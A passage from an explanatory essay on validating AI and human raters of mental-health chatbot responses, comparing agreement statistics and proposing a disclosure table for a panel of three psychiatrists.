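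Other studies show the same gap between models and people. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical experts and three language models rated descriptions of imaginary patients. The models' median agreement with one another was above 0.93 in every condition, but in one condition, agreement among all five raters on an item about threat fell to 0.10 because the models and the experts judged it differently. Adding models doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to human judgment. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study by Gurram in which a single model had a kappa of 0.567 with human verdicts and a combination of three models had a kappa of 0.432, while the two human raters agreed at 0.835.

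A developer should therefore test an AI rater against people before counting its vote. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) proposes checking separately whether the AI ranks responses in the same order as a clinician, uses the scale the same way, and scores more leniently than the clinician does. But the method averages each chatbot's scores over many conversations before calculating the intraclass correlation, so a high value would show only that the AI can rank chatbots, which is much easier than judging a single response.

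### A disclosure for one panel of three

Readers need enough information to judge the labels, whatever remedy a developer chooses. *Measurement Without Validity* criticizes Ouyang and colleagues for reporting percent agreement without correcting for chance. The paper's best example of good reporting is WebArena Verified, a benchmark for AI agents that browse the web, which had only four raters. Its developers reported a kappa of 0.83 over 812 tasks (95% interval 0.81 to 0.85) and explained that a second person had checked each label without seeing the first person's answer.

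The table applies the same principle to the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries and disclaimers, using the figures that Jafari and colleagues published.

| Item to disclose | Boundaries and disclaimers |
|---|---|
| Raters | Three certified psychiatrists with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience and different specialties |
| Preparation | 90 minutes of joint calibration |
| Task | Each scored the same 360 responses once, alone, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote them |
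| Single-rater reliability | ICC(2,1) = 0.087; 95% interval 0.051–0.123, for new responses and the same raters |
| Reliability of the panel's average | ICC(2,3) = 0.223 |
| Level differences | Averages of 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13; largest gap 1.69 points |
| Reliability if level is ignored | Roughly 0.2–0.3 for one rater and 0.4–0.6 for the average of three, estimated from the published figures |
| Known dispute | Whether a response must state that it comes from an AI |

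For the panel's average, a developer who blocks every response below a fixed score needs the 0.223 figure, while one who only wants to rank the responses can use the rough estimate of 0.4 to 0.6.

The disclosure should also list what remains unknown: how well three other psychiatrists would agree, how much of the disagreement came from professional principles, whether all three made the same mistake, and whether the responses they preferred would help real patients.

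If all three raters scored 30 of the responses again a few weeks later, the disclosure could also report how consistent each rater is. This would add only 90 ratings to the original 1,080.
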